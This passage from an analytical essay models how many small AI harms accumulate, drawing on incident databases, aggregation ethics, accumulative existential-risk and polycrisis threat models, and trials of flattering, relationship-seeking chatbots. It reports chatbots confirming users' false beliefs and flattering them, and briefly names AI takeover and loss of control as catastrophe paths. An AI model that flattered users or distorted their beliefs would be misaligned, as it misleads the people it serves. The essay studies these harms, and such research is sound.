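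In Li, Bickersteth and colleagues' data, most incidents harmed someone other than the user, often through deepfakes or other malicious use. They conclude that policymakers should pay more attention to people who never chose to use the technology. But they also note that the harms missing from the data, such as weaker critical thinking, addiction and isolation, may fall mainly on users, so including them could change who appears to be at risk.

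Jiao and colleagues collected 1,331 incidents involving children, most of them from a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Sexualisation was the most common specific harm to individual children, with 316 cases, compared with 79 of addiction or compulsive use. The researchers stress that this ranking reflects which harms become public. Journalists and courts notice sudden, shocking events, but dependence develops in private and rarely produces an incident anyone would report.

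Their list of possible harms also included desensitisation and the erosion of trust in public information, but the coders assigned none of the 1,331 incidents to either. Such harms may be rare among children, or the coders may have put them under other headings. But both harms develop gradually, so they would probably be missing from a collection of events even if they were common.

Slow harm does enter the databases when it ends in disaster, as with the boy who used Character.AI. But they record his death and not the months of messages before it, none of which need have crossed a safety threshold, as Jiao and colleagues observe. A similar record of Wöhler's axles would list which ones broke but not how many turns each had made.

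Developers hold most of the missing half of the data, the logs of what their systems told each user. They usually don't learn what happened to that user later, while families, doctors and courts see the outcome without the logs. Gomez and colleagues call this detection asymmetry and use it to argue for mandatory reporting, because developers also have the least incentive to report. The asymmetry makes it hard for anyone to match loads with failures to find N for the Palmgren-Miner rule.

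### Why thresholds are high

Lower thresholds would have drawbacks. California's legislators wanted early warning of threats to public safety from the most advanced models, and the statute says they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies. Covering flattery or small errors would do little to serve those aims. A company that had to investigate and document every minor harm might also have less time for the serious ones.

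Regulators would also have to read the reports. If OpenAI had to file a separate report every week for each of the 500,000 users, and an official spent ten minutes on each one, the work would take more than 2,000 full-time staff for one product and one kind of harm. Atherton and McGregor similarly warn their editors that if the threshold is too low, every software defect becomes an incident, but they also warn against recording only severe injuries.

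Minor harms are also harder to attribute to AI. Editors of the AI Incident Database ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. Paeth and colleagues note that sometimes even the developer cannot answer this, because logs may be incomplete or lost. It can also be unclear whether a psychological or other intangible harm occurred at all.

When harm accumulates, this test is even harder to pass if editors apply it to each event. Suppose 1,000 misleading replies are enough to cause a bad outcome and a user receives 1,100. The outcome would have happened without any particular one of them, so no reply passes the test, even though together they caused the harm. Editors would have to apply the test to the whole series.

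Trained people disagree about what went wrong even in well-documented incidents. Two members of Jiao and colleagues' team independently classified 150 incidents. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.73 for the kind of harm and 0.67 for the kind of failure, both below the 0.80 usually required for firm conclusions. Agreement would probably be lower for minor harms, which have less evidence and no clear event.

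Paeth and colleagues reply that uncertainty has not stopped incident reporting in aviation or cybersecurity, and they recommend recording how certain each fact is. This would help when the cause of a harm is unclear, but it would not reduce the number of reports. The burden on companies and regulators is a good reason not to require a separate report for every minor harm, but a weaker reason not to count such harms automatically, since nobody would have to read about each one.

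## Where the harm accumulates and how much each event adds

Software could count minor harms, but someone would still have to decide which harms belong in the same total and how much each one adds. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 misleading replies, each wrongly naming the same local newspaper as its source. Suppose also that 1,000 such replies would bring a typical user to some defined bad outcome.

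If one user receives all the replies, that user's damage sum is 1. If 1,000 users receive one reply each, each user's sum is 0.001. Those sums add up to 1, but no user is near the outcome. The newspaper also accumulates harm, and it might lose more trust if 1,000 people each see one false citation than if one person sees them all.

### One person harmed often or many people harmed once

The Palmgren-Miner rule applies directly only to a single user who receives every reply. For 1,000 users, it gives a separate forecast for each, and the number who reach the outcome depends on whether the damage accumulates.

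| How the harm works | One user receives 1,000 replies | 1,000 users receive one reply each |
|---|---|---|
| Damage accumulates, and everyone can take 999 replies but not 1,000 | 1 case | No cases |
| Each reply has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing the outcome by itself | 0.63 cases on average | 1 case on average |

Spreading the replies across more users prevents the outcome if damage accumulates, but if each reply acts alone, slightly more users reach the outcome, because a user who has already reached it cannot reach it again. A company that reported only its total would report 1,000 misleading replies in all four situations.

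An average per user would not be enough either, because an average near zero can hide a group that is doing badly. Li and colleagues cite a study of adolescents in which social media use was associated with better momentary well-being for some, worse for others, and little or no difference for the rest. They add that searching for such groups can produce unreliable findings unless researchers design the study well.

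### Whether small harms to many people add up morally

Even if none of the 1,000 users comes near the outcome, each may have suffered a small harm. Philosophers disagree about how morally bad those harms are together.

The best-known example comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), retold in the New Statesman. A thousand torturers have a thousand victims, each already in mild pain. Each torturer presses a button that increases every victim's pain by one step, too little for anyone to notice. After a thousand steps, all the victims are in agony. Parfit wanted to refute the belief, quoted in Shrader-Frechette (1987), that an act's effects cannot make it wrong if nobody can perceive them. He answers that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm.

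Each victim in this example receives all thousand steps and so has a damage sum of 1. Parfit's argument is about who is responsible when harm accumulates in one person. It doesn't show that a single step for each of a million people would be equally bad. If a thousand AI products each flatter the same people slightly, the argument suggests that every developer shares the blame, even if no user could notice the effect of any one product.

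The same reasoning covers the earlier case of a user who receives 1,100 misleading replies when 1,000 would be enough.

Parfit warns, however, against deciding what to do by dividing a joint effect into equal shares. In another of his examples, four people standing on a platform can save 100 trapped miners, and five people are available. If all five stand there, each one's share is 20 lives. But the fifth person saves no additional miners and could have saved ten other people elsewhere.

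Damage fractions are shares of the same kind. A company responsible for 50 of the 1,100 replies did about 5 percent of the damage, but if it alone had behaved perfectly, the user would still have received the other 1,050. A damage sum estimates how close someone is to the outcome, not how much a particular fix would help.

Shrader-Frechette argues that probabilistic risk assessment handles supposedly imperceptible effects on large numbers of people better than Parfit's approach does. An analyst using it would estimate how much an act raises each person's chance of serious harm. If each of five million people faces an unnoticed one-in-a-million risk of death, the expected number of deaths is five.

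The same figures appear in an argument that small harms can outweigh a death. Norcross, in *Comparing Harms*, asks whether it could be right to kill an innocent person to spare a vast number of people another hour of a minor headache. Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, argues in three steps that enough headaches can be worse than a death:

1. It is better that one person dies than that five million people each run a one-in-a-million risk of dying.
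2. It is better that five million people each run that risk than that each has a moderate headache for 24 hours.
3. It is therefore better that one person dies than that five million people have the headache.

The second step is more plausible than it may sound, because someone who drives across town for painkillers accepts some risk of a fatal crash. The conclusion also requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Some philosophers deny this.

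Another version of the argument uses a chain of harms from death down to a headache. If enough cases of each harm can outweigh one case of the next worse harm, then enough headaches can outweigh a death. This works only if the chain has a finite number of steps. Harms with badness 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on keep getting worse but never reach 1. In *Aggregating harms*, Carlson (2008) also rejects Norcross's case, arguing that its main argument relies on a false assumption and that a supporting analogy is dubious.

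If Norcross is right, a regulator could in principle add up minor AI harms across all users and compare the total with a death. The total would measure how bad the harms are but, unlike a Palmgren-Miner damage sum, would not predict failure at a certain value.

Alex Voorhoeve's *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014) defends a middle position, limited aggregation. On this view, people have a stronger claim to help the more they stand to lose, and claims add up across people only if each is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. Many people facing paralysis could outweigh one person facing death, but no number of people with headaches could. Zhang's *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation* (2024) also defends partial aggregation, and justifies it by what can be said on behalf of each individual instead of by adding up numbers directly.

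Limited aggregation rules out a single total with fixed weights, because how much a harm counts depends on the alternative. Preventing a million minor annoyances would count for nothing against saving a life, but would count fully against preventing half a million similar annoyances. A regulator would have to know what each person stands to lose, including from harms that have built up, and the hourly count of Grok images does not include this information. A user with a damage sum of 0.9 may have a strong claim to protection from further small harms, while 900 users with sums of 0.001 may each have a very weak one.

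A regulator would also have to decide how much it may demand of a company to prevent harms that are small for each person. In *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers*, McMahan (2021) examines the similar question of what people may do in defence against someone who would inflict a small but perceptible harm on each of many victims.

### Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis

An institution can fail even when none of its members is close to a bad outcome. Suppose the false citations would ruin a user after 1,000 replies and the newspaper after 10 million. If 20,000 users receive 500 replies each, every user has a damage sum of 0.5, but the newspaper's sum is 1. Each reply therefore needs separate damage fractions for the user and the newspaper, which should not be added together.

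Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, applies the idea of accumulation to the whole of society. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a collapse from which humanity can never recover. Most discussions of AI expect such a catastrophe to come from one decisive event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. Kasirzadeh proposes a different path:

1. Many separate AI systems cause local disruptions, some of them minor.
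2. Each disruption spreads through the parts of society connected to it, for example from the job market to politics.
3. Disruptions from different systems amplify each other.
4. Society becomes less able to correct itself, so a new disruption is more likely to make existing problems worse.
5. A triggering event then causes a collapse that society cannot reverse.

Her illustration is set in 2040, when AI has already damaged public debate, digital security, privacy, employment and civil rights. A cyberattack cuts off power across three continents. Financial markets collapse, people who no longer trust official information start rioting, and governments busy with their own crises cannot coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

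Only the first step closely resembles the Palmgren-Miner rule. The third is a form of load interaction, which the rule excludes. The fifth changes the meaning of failure, because collapse depends on the strength of the trigger as well as on earlier damage. A healthy society might survive a blackout that would bring down a weakened one. As damage accumulates, a smaller shock is enough to cause collapse, so a forecast would need both a running total of the damage and an estimate of the shocks to come.

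*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control in much the same way and classifies it as a non-linear risk. Non-linearity alone would not rule out a damage sum, since damage that speeds up can still give fractions that add up to one. Interaction between disruptions is a more serious problem for the sum.

Kasirzadeh answers two objections. The first is that earlier civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out or losing its future. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide. The second is that nobody could track so many small, interacting disruptions. She replies that acknowledging the complexity allows better-targeted monitoring, and suggests simulations to refine the hypothesis.

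The second reply gives a reason to monitor but no method for doing it. Kasirzadeh lists factors to consider when setting a critical threshold, including past trends and expert opinion, but leaves its value to later work. She also says that how to calculate the combined effect of small risks is an open problem. Her paper makes the path to collapse easier to examine, but it doesn't show how likely that path is or how far society might have moved along it.

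### Bales's polycrisis model

In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by assuming that power remains spread among many people and institutions, that change is slow enough for humans to respond, and that no AI agent pursues a goal without limit.

| Claim | What it requires | Bales's support |
|---|---|---|
| HARMS | AI causes several distinct kinds of harm | Cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, weapons, accidents, job losses and concentrated wealth |
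| INTERACTION | The harms together are much worse than the sum of what each would cause alone | Some harms weaken society's ability to deal with others |
| CATASTROPHE | The combined harm causes or amounts to an existential catastrophe | Extreme concentration of power, loss of human control over decisions, or an AI takeover |

Bales describes four ways one harm can make others worse. Inequality can cause unrest that weakens the state. Repeated emergencies can use up money and staff, as COVID-19 did in British hospitals. Wealthy people who can protect themselves from the harms have less reason to act. Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what the problem is.

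These effects could also form a loop. Disinformation might damage the economy and raise unemployment, which could leave more people alienated and open to disinformation. An initial harm of 1 grows to a total of 2 if each round adds half as much harm as the one before, and to 10 if each round adds 90 percent as much. If each round adds as much as the last, the total grows without limit. Bales is therefore most worried about loops that weaken slowly or not at all.

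INTERACTION does not by itself contradict the Palmgren-Miner rule. Bales compares combined harm with the sum of separate harms, whereas the rule adds fractions of the exposure that would cause failure. In Kortenkamp's yeast experiment, eight chemicals together had a much larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, yet a sum of fractions still predicted the combined effect well. The rule fails if one harm changes how much of another a society can withstand, as Bales's four mechanisms would. For example, if a country loses half its emergency staff, the number of cyberattacks it can withstand, N, changes.

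Bales claims only that this path is plausible enough to deserve study. He accepts that interactions can also reduce harm, for instance if a dramatic accident leads to careful regulation, but he sets this aside because he wants to understand how things could go badly wrong.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, argues that Kasirzadeh's account of gradual catastrophe considers only feedback that increases risk and describes a society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition. He thinks people would interpret what was happening, organise and fight over it, and the path could branch or reverse. This slightly overstates the omission, because Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and mentions feedback that contains a crisis, though she does not model either in detail.

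Jedlička's point about interpretation creates another difficulty for a count. If customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money, and the bank fails even if it was sound. A society might also react to a published damage sum, whereas a steel beam does not react to an engineer's estimate of its remaining life. A high figure could lead to reforms that prevent the collapse or to a panic that speeds it up.

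### One society and no S-N curve

A weakened institution may give no warning. Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, gives the example of banks, which kept less and less cash in reserve over decades of deregulation. A bank that ran short could borrow from others, so individual shortages did not lead to stricter rules. The system coped with shocks until reserves fell to a tipping point. Counting bank failures before then would have made the system look safe.

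Vredenburgh also asks how regulators should apply the precautionary principle, which is roughly that they should avoid policies with a suitable likelihood of very serious harm. The principle would probably allow a single new AI system, which adds very little risk and may bring large benefits, but it might require caution if applied to all such systems together. It does not specify whether to assess systems individually or together, and Vredenburgh doubts that politicians will assess them together.

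Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, whose paper on surviving AI she was discussing, agree that this is a political problem. They reply that an ideal decision-maker would also consider that this year's AI development makes further development more likely. As risk rises each year, it must eventually exceed what the principle allows, even if nobody can tell when.

Calculating a damage sum requires knowing where such a point lies, not just that it exists. Slange and colleagues had about 480 tests to work with, but there is only one global society, and it has not failed. If it has survived a million events of some severity, and the damage from them never heals, we know only that N is more than a million. The damage sum would be 0.91 if N is 1.1 million, but 0.00001 if N is 100 billion.

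Past collapses offer little help, partly because they may be like fatigue tests on a different material. Kasirzadeh herself replies to her critics that the modern world is much more interconnected than earlier civilisations. A simulation can run thousands of collapses, but its failure point depends on the modeller's assumptions unless real cases confirm them.

Smaller institutions are more promising to study because there are thousands of local newspapers, small banks and schools, and some close every year. Researchers could compare how much AI-related harm each had suffered with whether and when it closed. They would have to allow for other causes of closure, such as falling advertising revenue, and the result might apply only to the kind of institution studied.

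Researchers could also measure remaining strength directly. Since the financial crisis, central banks have used stress tests to estimate whether banks would have enough capital and cash after a sudden shock. Vredenburgh suggests developing similar tests for society's vulnerability to AI. A newsroom could, for example, run a drill to see how many forged documents its staff can check in a day. Repeating the drill each year would reveal any decline, even if N is unknown.

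### What a severity level is worth

Even with a single bearer and a clear outcome, adding up harm requires knowing how much damage events of different severity do. Severity scales for AI incidents are usually ordinal, so they rank incidents without measuring the distances between them. A Level 4 incident is worse than a Level 2 incident, but not necessarily twice as bad.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker rates incidents from 0 to 5 for ten kinds of harm. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analyses 1,498 of its incidents and warns that the steps between ratings cannot be assumed to be equal. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents are rated 1 and only 10 are rated 5.

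These incidents affected different people, so they don't form a damage sum, but they show how much the damage from each incident depends on the exponent k from Basquin's law. In the table, a rating of 5 is assumed to be five times as severe as a rating of 1, and one incident rated 1 does one unit of damage.

| Exponent k | Damage from 1,166 incidents rated 1 | Damage from 10 incidents rated 5 |
|---|---|---|
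| 1 | 1,166 | 50 |
| 3 | 1,166 | 1,250 |
| 5 | 1,166 | 31,250 |

The mild incidents do 23 times as much damage as the severe ones with k = 1, but only about a twenty-seventh as much with k = 5. The spacing of the levels matters just as much. If each level is ten times as severe as the one below it, the 10 severe incidents do 86 times as much damage as the mild ones even with k = 1. Giudici and colleagues also do not define the levels, so a rating of 1 may mean a small loss or practically none, in which case the 1,166 mild incidents should add nothing.

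A harm one tenth as severe as another does one tenth as much damage if k = 1 and one hundred-thousandth as much if k = 5. The total damage from small harms also depends on how common they are. If harms one tenth as severe are 100 times as common, they do more total damage than the larger ones when k is below 2, and less when k is above 2. Incident databases leave out most of the small harms, so they can't be used to determine which total is larger.

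A high exponent also magnifies mistakes in the ratings. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that editors of the AI Incident Database often rate the same incident differently because they have incomplete information. Suppose raters are as likely to double an event's true severity as to halve it. With k = 1, the average estimate of damage is 25 percent too high. With k = 5, it is about 16 times the true value, because the overestimates far outweigh the underestimates.

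Vei and colleagues propose using rankings instead of numerical scores. This avoids false precision and can help an agency set priorities, but the ranking depends on what the agency summarises. Giudici and colleagues use one measure that rises as more incidents receive high ratings, and another that reflects how unevenly incidents are spread across the levels. For direct harm, the first puts malicious content at the top and environmental harm at the bottom. The second, which combines direct, indirect and inferred harm, reverses those positions. Environmental harm scores high on it largely because the incidents are concentrated at one level, and Giudici and colleagues caution that a high score doesn't mean greater severity. Neither measure shows how many Level 1 events do as much damage as one Level 4 event, which a damage sum requires.

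### Data that could fix the exponent

If investigators know how many events of two severities, S₁ and S₂, lead to the same outcome, they can calculate the exponent:

k = ln(N₁/N₂) / ln(S₂/S₁)

The exponent k depends on the severity scale. For Singh's light bulbs, k is about 6.7 if severity means velocity change and about 3.2 if it means acceleration. Both figures are rough, and neither is a general exponent for light bulbs.

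For an ordinal scale, investigators could skip k and estimate the weight of each level directly. Suppose users typically reach some outcome after 8,000 Level 1 events or 500 Level 2 events. One Level 2 event then counts as 16 Level 1 events, regardless of what the labels mean. With five levels, investigators would need five values of N. To estimate them, they would need records of many people with different mixtures of events, including both those who reached the outcome and those who did not.

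Chat logs matched with later outcomes could provide such records, but they would not by themselves establish causation. Li and colleagues point out that someone who becomes more isolated while using an assistant may be isolated because of it, using it because of the isolation, or both. If lonely users also received more flattering replies, the weight for flattery would be too high. Investigators would have to measure users before the exposure and repeatedly during it.

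A randomised trial could avoid some of this confusion if the outcome were mild and reversible, such as a set fall in how carefully people check an assistant's work. Severity would need a natural unit, such as the dollar size of the assistant's error. One group could see a single error of $100 and another ten errors of $10. The ten small errors would do as much damage as the large one if k = 1, and a tenth as much if k = 2.

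The same trial could hardly distinguish k = 4 from k = 5, because the small errors would have almost no effect in either case. Errors of $50 would work better, since 16 of them would match the large error if k = 4, and 32 would if k = 5. But a result for $50 errors might not hold for $1 errors, which could be below the damage threshold and add nothing.

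## Whether repeated minor AI harms leave lasting damage

Real damage from an AI error may not last. A chatbot might shake someone's confidence on Monday, and the effect might be gone by Friday. The Palmgren-Miner rule treats Monday's damage as permanent. If people recover, counting every minor harm they have suffered overstates how close they are to a bad outcome, and the overstatement grows the longer the count runs.

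### A damage sum that can fall

The noise and lifting rules restart the sum each day instead of estimating how fast people recover. A more flexible approach is to let damage fade at a steady recovery rate, r. Suppose that harmful events arrive at an average rate λ and that each adds an amount d to the damage sum D. Then

dD/dt = λd − rD

The left side is the speed at which D changes. New events raise D by λd per day, and recovery lowers it in proportion to the damage already there. If D starts at zero, its value after t days is

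D(t) = (λd/r) × (1 − e^(−rt))

As t grows, D levels off at λd/r. In the Palmgren-Miner rule, r is zero, so D equals λdt and keeps rising.

Suppose each event adds damage d = 0.01, so that 100 events would cause the outcome if none of it faded. Suppose also that damage fades at a rate r = 0.1 per day, so that it halves about every seven days once the events stop.

| Events per day | Time to reach D = 1 without recovery | Level at which D settles with recovery | Time to reach D = 1 with recovery |
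|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 days | 0.5 | Never |
| 10 | 10 days | 1.0 | Never quite |
| 15 | About 7 days | 1.5 | About 11 days |

A user who experiences five events a day has experienced 1,825 after a year. Without recovery, the damage sum would have passed 1 long before and reached 18. With recovery, it is still 0.5. A user who experiences 15 events a day reaches the outcome after 165 events, even with recovery. Whether the outcome occurs therefore depends on the total count if damage is permanent and on the rate if it fades. The critical rate, r/d, is ten events a day in this example.

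An average rate can mislead if the events come in bursts. Someone who experiences 35 events every Saturday also averages five a day, but D peaks at about 0.7 each week. If the same person instead experienced 150 events on one day each month, D would pass 1 on the first of those days. Anyone monitoring the rate therefore has to measure it over a period no longer than the damage takes to fade.

A damage sum can also level off because people adapt. Suppose that damage never fades but each event adds 2 percent less than the one before, perhaps because the user grows more sceptical. If the first event adds d = 0.01, the total never exceeds 0.5. While exposure continues, this user may look much like one who recovers. Two weeks after exposure stops, however, D has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.12 in the user who recovers and is still 0.5 in the user who adapted.

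To estimate r, researchers have to follow the same people and measure them again after the exposure ends. They also need to vary the exposure, or they can't tell its effect from other changes in people's lives. They should measure benefits too, because an AI system that flatters a user may also comfort them.

### How often harmful conversations occur

Developers hold logs that could be used to estimate λ. In *Who's in Charge?*, the study mentioned earlier, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) had Claude models rate 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for "disempowerment potential". A conversation has this potential if it could give the user false beliefs, replace their moral judgement, or lead them to act against their values. Failing to correct a wrong statistic counts as mild, and confirming a user's delusion about a government plot counts as severe.

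The most common severe type was the distortion of beliefs, which occurred in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, someone who has five conversations a day would have such a conversation about every nine months. At the example's recovery rate, the damage from one would be gone long before the next.

But the risk is unevenly spread. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1 percent of those on software development. Someone who discusses a relationship with Claude five times a day might have such a conversation every two or three days, and damage that takes a week to halve would then build up. Sharma and colleagues could not check how many people use Claude this way, because they examined each conversation separately to protect privacy. Their figures, like OpenAI's weekly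 0.07 percent, don't show whether the same people are affected repeatedly.

Conversations with the potential for harm also don't always cause it. In 0.048 percent of conversations, the researchers found signs that a user had adopted a false belief and often acted on it, for instance by ending a relationship. In another 0.018 percent, users had typically sent a message that Claude drafted and then regretted it. The true rates are probably higher, since many users who regret something never return to the conversation to say so.

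According to the paper, such episodes compound. Someone who acts on distorted beliefs ends up in situations that reflect those beliefs, and may drift further from what they value. The data can't test this across conversations, but there is a hint of it within single conversations. When Claude had moderately or severely distorted a user's beliefs, the distortion usually grew as the conversation went on. Users asked for confirmation, received it and built on it. When users asked Claude for moral verdicts, the pattern was mostly stable. Whether harm accumulates may therefore depend on the kind of harm, even with the same chatbot.

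The rise in disempowerment potential between late 2024 and late 2025 was measured in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate. It could reflect changes in the model, in who gives ratings, or in how freely people confide in an AI. Even if the rise is real, it means that λ has gone up across Claude's users, which doesn't show that D has gone up in any of them. Worryingly, users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than to conversations in general, so complaints would be a poor way to find these events.

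### Biased and flattering answers

Laboratory experiments can follow one person through hundreds of exposures. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, showed people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Half of the sets were sad. They trained an AI on the answers, which leaned slightly towards "sad". The AI exaggerated this bias and classified about 65 percent of new sets as sad.

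Another 50 people did the task with this AI, giving their own answer in each of 300 trials before they saw the AI's. They called 49.9 percent of the sets sad before working with the AI, 50.7 percent in the first block of trials with it, and 61.4 percent in the last block. People who worked with human partners did not become more biased in this way.

Glickman and Sharot's face task is the clearest evidence that many small AI errors can add up in one person. The damage probably has a ceiling, because someone who copied the AI perfectly would call about 65 percent of the sets of faces sad. The researchers measured this bias between exposures but not after a break, so the task gives no estimate of r. Participants did show a sign of self-correction before the AI appeared. They began with a small bias of their own, calling 52.2 percent of the sets sad, and lost it within a few blocks. An accurate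 AI also improved people's judgement, so repeated exposure can help as well as harm.

Flattery is closer to what chatbot users experience every day, and even one flattering conversation may affect them. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study in which Cheng and colleagues found that flattering answers can make people less willing to repair a conflict. But Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested 1,099 people after a single conversation about a conflict and found that a flattering AI did not make them blame the other person more than a neutral AI did (*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*).

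The main trial lasted three weeks and had 1,364 participants. Some discussed personal problems every other day with an AI that flattered them, stayed neutral or challenged their views, and a control group used no AI. At the end, people with the flattering AI rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one. They spent just as much time with other people, felt just as understood by them and were no less humble about their own opinions.

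The flattering AI also narrowed the gap between people's willingness to ask an AI for advice and their willingness to ask friends or family. This effect appeared early and then stayed about the same, whereas it should have grown from week to week if damage simply accumulated. Fast recovery could explain the plateau. For D to reach 95 percent of its final level within a week, r would have to be at least 0.43 per day, so damage would halve in under two days. But a single lasting change of attitude in the first few days would produce the same pattern. Ibrahim and colleagues varied the style of the AI and not the number of conversations, so we can't tell from their trial which explanation is right.

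One measure that did grow over the three weeks was how well people felt the AI understood them, especially the flattering AI, even though it kept no memory of earlier conversations. It is hard to tell from the trial whether this is a benefit or an early stage of dependence. The feeling did not carry over into people's other relationships.

### A month of daily conversations

Few studies have controlled the strength of an AI's behaviour as precisely as a fatigue tester controls stress, but *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) came close. The researchers altered the internal calculations of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to vary how strongly it sought a relationship with the user, for example by showing emotion and sharing "personal" experiences. They created five versions, from cold and formal to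 very warm, and randomly assigned them to 2,028 British adults, who talked to the AI for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

The warmer versions caused more attachment, but attachment peaked with the moderately warm version and was lower with the warmest, which many people seemed to find off-putting. In an S-N curve, a stronger load does more damage. A severity weighting for AI companionship would have to rank the versions by their measured effects, because ranking them by how strongly they behave like a friend would wrongly put the warmest version at the top.

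Repeated use also moved different measures in opposite directions. In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as people tired of the warm versions and came to like the cold ones. Sadness at the end of conversations rose by about 2 points a week, and slightly faster with the warm versions. Most of that rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. Twenty-three percent of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues regard as a possible sign of dependence. They estimate that one extra person develops this pattern for every 23 who use a warm version instead of a cold one.

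After four weeks, the warm and cold versions of the AI did not differ measurably in their effects on loneliness, depression, anxiety or general well-being. People who discussed emotional topics ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people typically differ). This may be a missed benefit rather than a harm, since people who had emotional conversations for a month ended up with about the same emotional health as people who had talked to the AI only once.

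That last group consisted of 1,506 people in a parallel trial, who had one conversation and answered questions a month later. One conversation with a warm version had no significant effect on the wish for AI companionship, whereas four weeks of conversations raised it by about 6 points. The difference could reflect accumulation, but it could also reflect timing, because the four-week group answered at the end of those weeks, while the single-conversation group had had a month to recover. With r = 0.1 per day, only about 5 percent of a single conversation's effect would remain after a month. A fair test would have measured both groups a month after their last conversation. Kirk and colleagues also did not assign people randomly between the two trials.

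The effect of time spent with a chatbot is harder to isolate when people choose how long to use it. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned the topic and whether people typed or spoke, but not the amount of use, and participants' daily averages ranged from 1 to 28 minutes. Heavier users ended the month lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for participants' starting levels. But loneliness may have led people to use the chatbot more, rather than the reverse.

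Across the whole sample, loneliness fell slightly over the month, and so did time with other people. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes, because every participant used a chatbot. Participants who scored high on emotional dependence early on tended to score lower by the end. They may have adapted, but extreme scores tend to move back towards the average anyway.

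Some repeated AI use helps people. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), researchers randomly gave some students an AI designed to support well-being. Those students reported more positive feelings than the others, by 0.23 standard deviations at week 4 and 0.33 at week 6, and their loneliness fell faster. Benefits may therefore build up with repetition too, and anyone who counted only the harmful replies would misjudge such a product.

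The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that daily texting with an AI relieved loneliness less than daily texting with a randomly chosen fellow participant. The human pairs had met briefly in person, which may have given them an advantage. Even if an AI companion makes someone less lonely than having no company, it could still leave them lonelier than they would have been with a friend.

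### Doctors who work with AI

Loss of skill is a plausible example of lasting damage, because a skill can take years to build. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to spot growths in the bowel. After its introduction, the doctors worked with the AI on some days and without it on others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

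The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and 22.4 percent of 648 patients afterwards. The difference is 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

Many things besides AI changed at the same time. Poland suspended its national screening programme, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists, so the number of examinations nearly doubled. Detection rates fell most at the centres where they had started highest, which may partly have been a return to normal after a few unusually good months. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against concluding that AI alone was the cause, in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). *From P(doom)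 to P(harm) in healthcare* (Loaiza-Bonilla and Thaker, 2026), which proposes a system for monitoring small clinical harms, treats skill loss as a hypothesis to watch.

Even if AI did cause the fall, the study doesn't show that the damage lasts. When the researchers measured the doctors' performance, the doctors were still using AI on other days, and nobody tested them after a break from it. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI support become less focused and less motivated without it. Attention might return within days, while a lost skill could take months to relearn. The study also didn't compare heavy and light users of the AI, so it can't show how much damage each use adds.

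AI support is supposed to compensate for any such loss. In the months after its introduction, detection was 25.3 percent with AI and 22.4 percent without it, compared with 28.4 percent before. In a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials, AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors in those trials may have done worse than usual when the AI was off, which would exaggerate the gain.

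A longer study, by contrast, found that doctors' detection without AI did not decline. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial in a medical journal, describes how Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at a single centre for three years, using more than 4,700 matched examinations. Doctors who started with a detection rate of at least 25 percent improved, with and without AI, and the others stayed about the same. If each use of AI did a little permanent damage, three years of use should have done far more damage than three months. The doctors may have adapted, or learned from the AI where to look. However, some of the researchers had developed the AI system, and neither study tested beginners, who might never acquire the skill.

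### What happens when people stop

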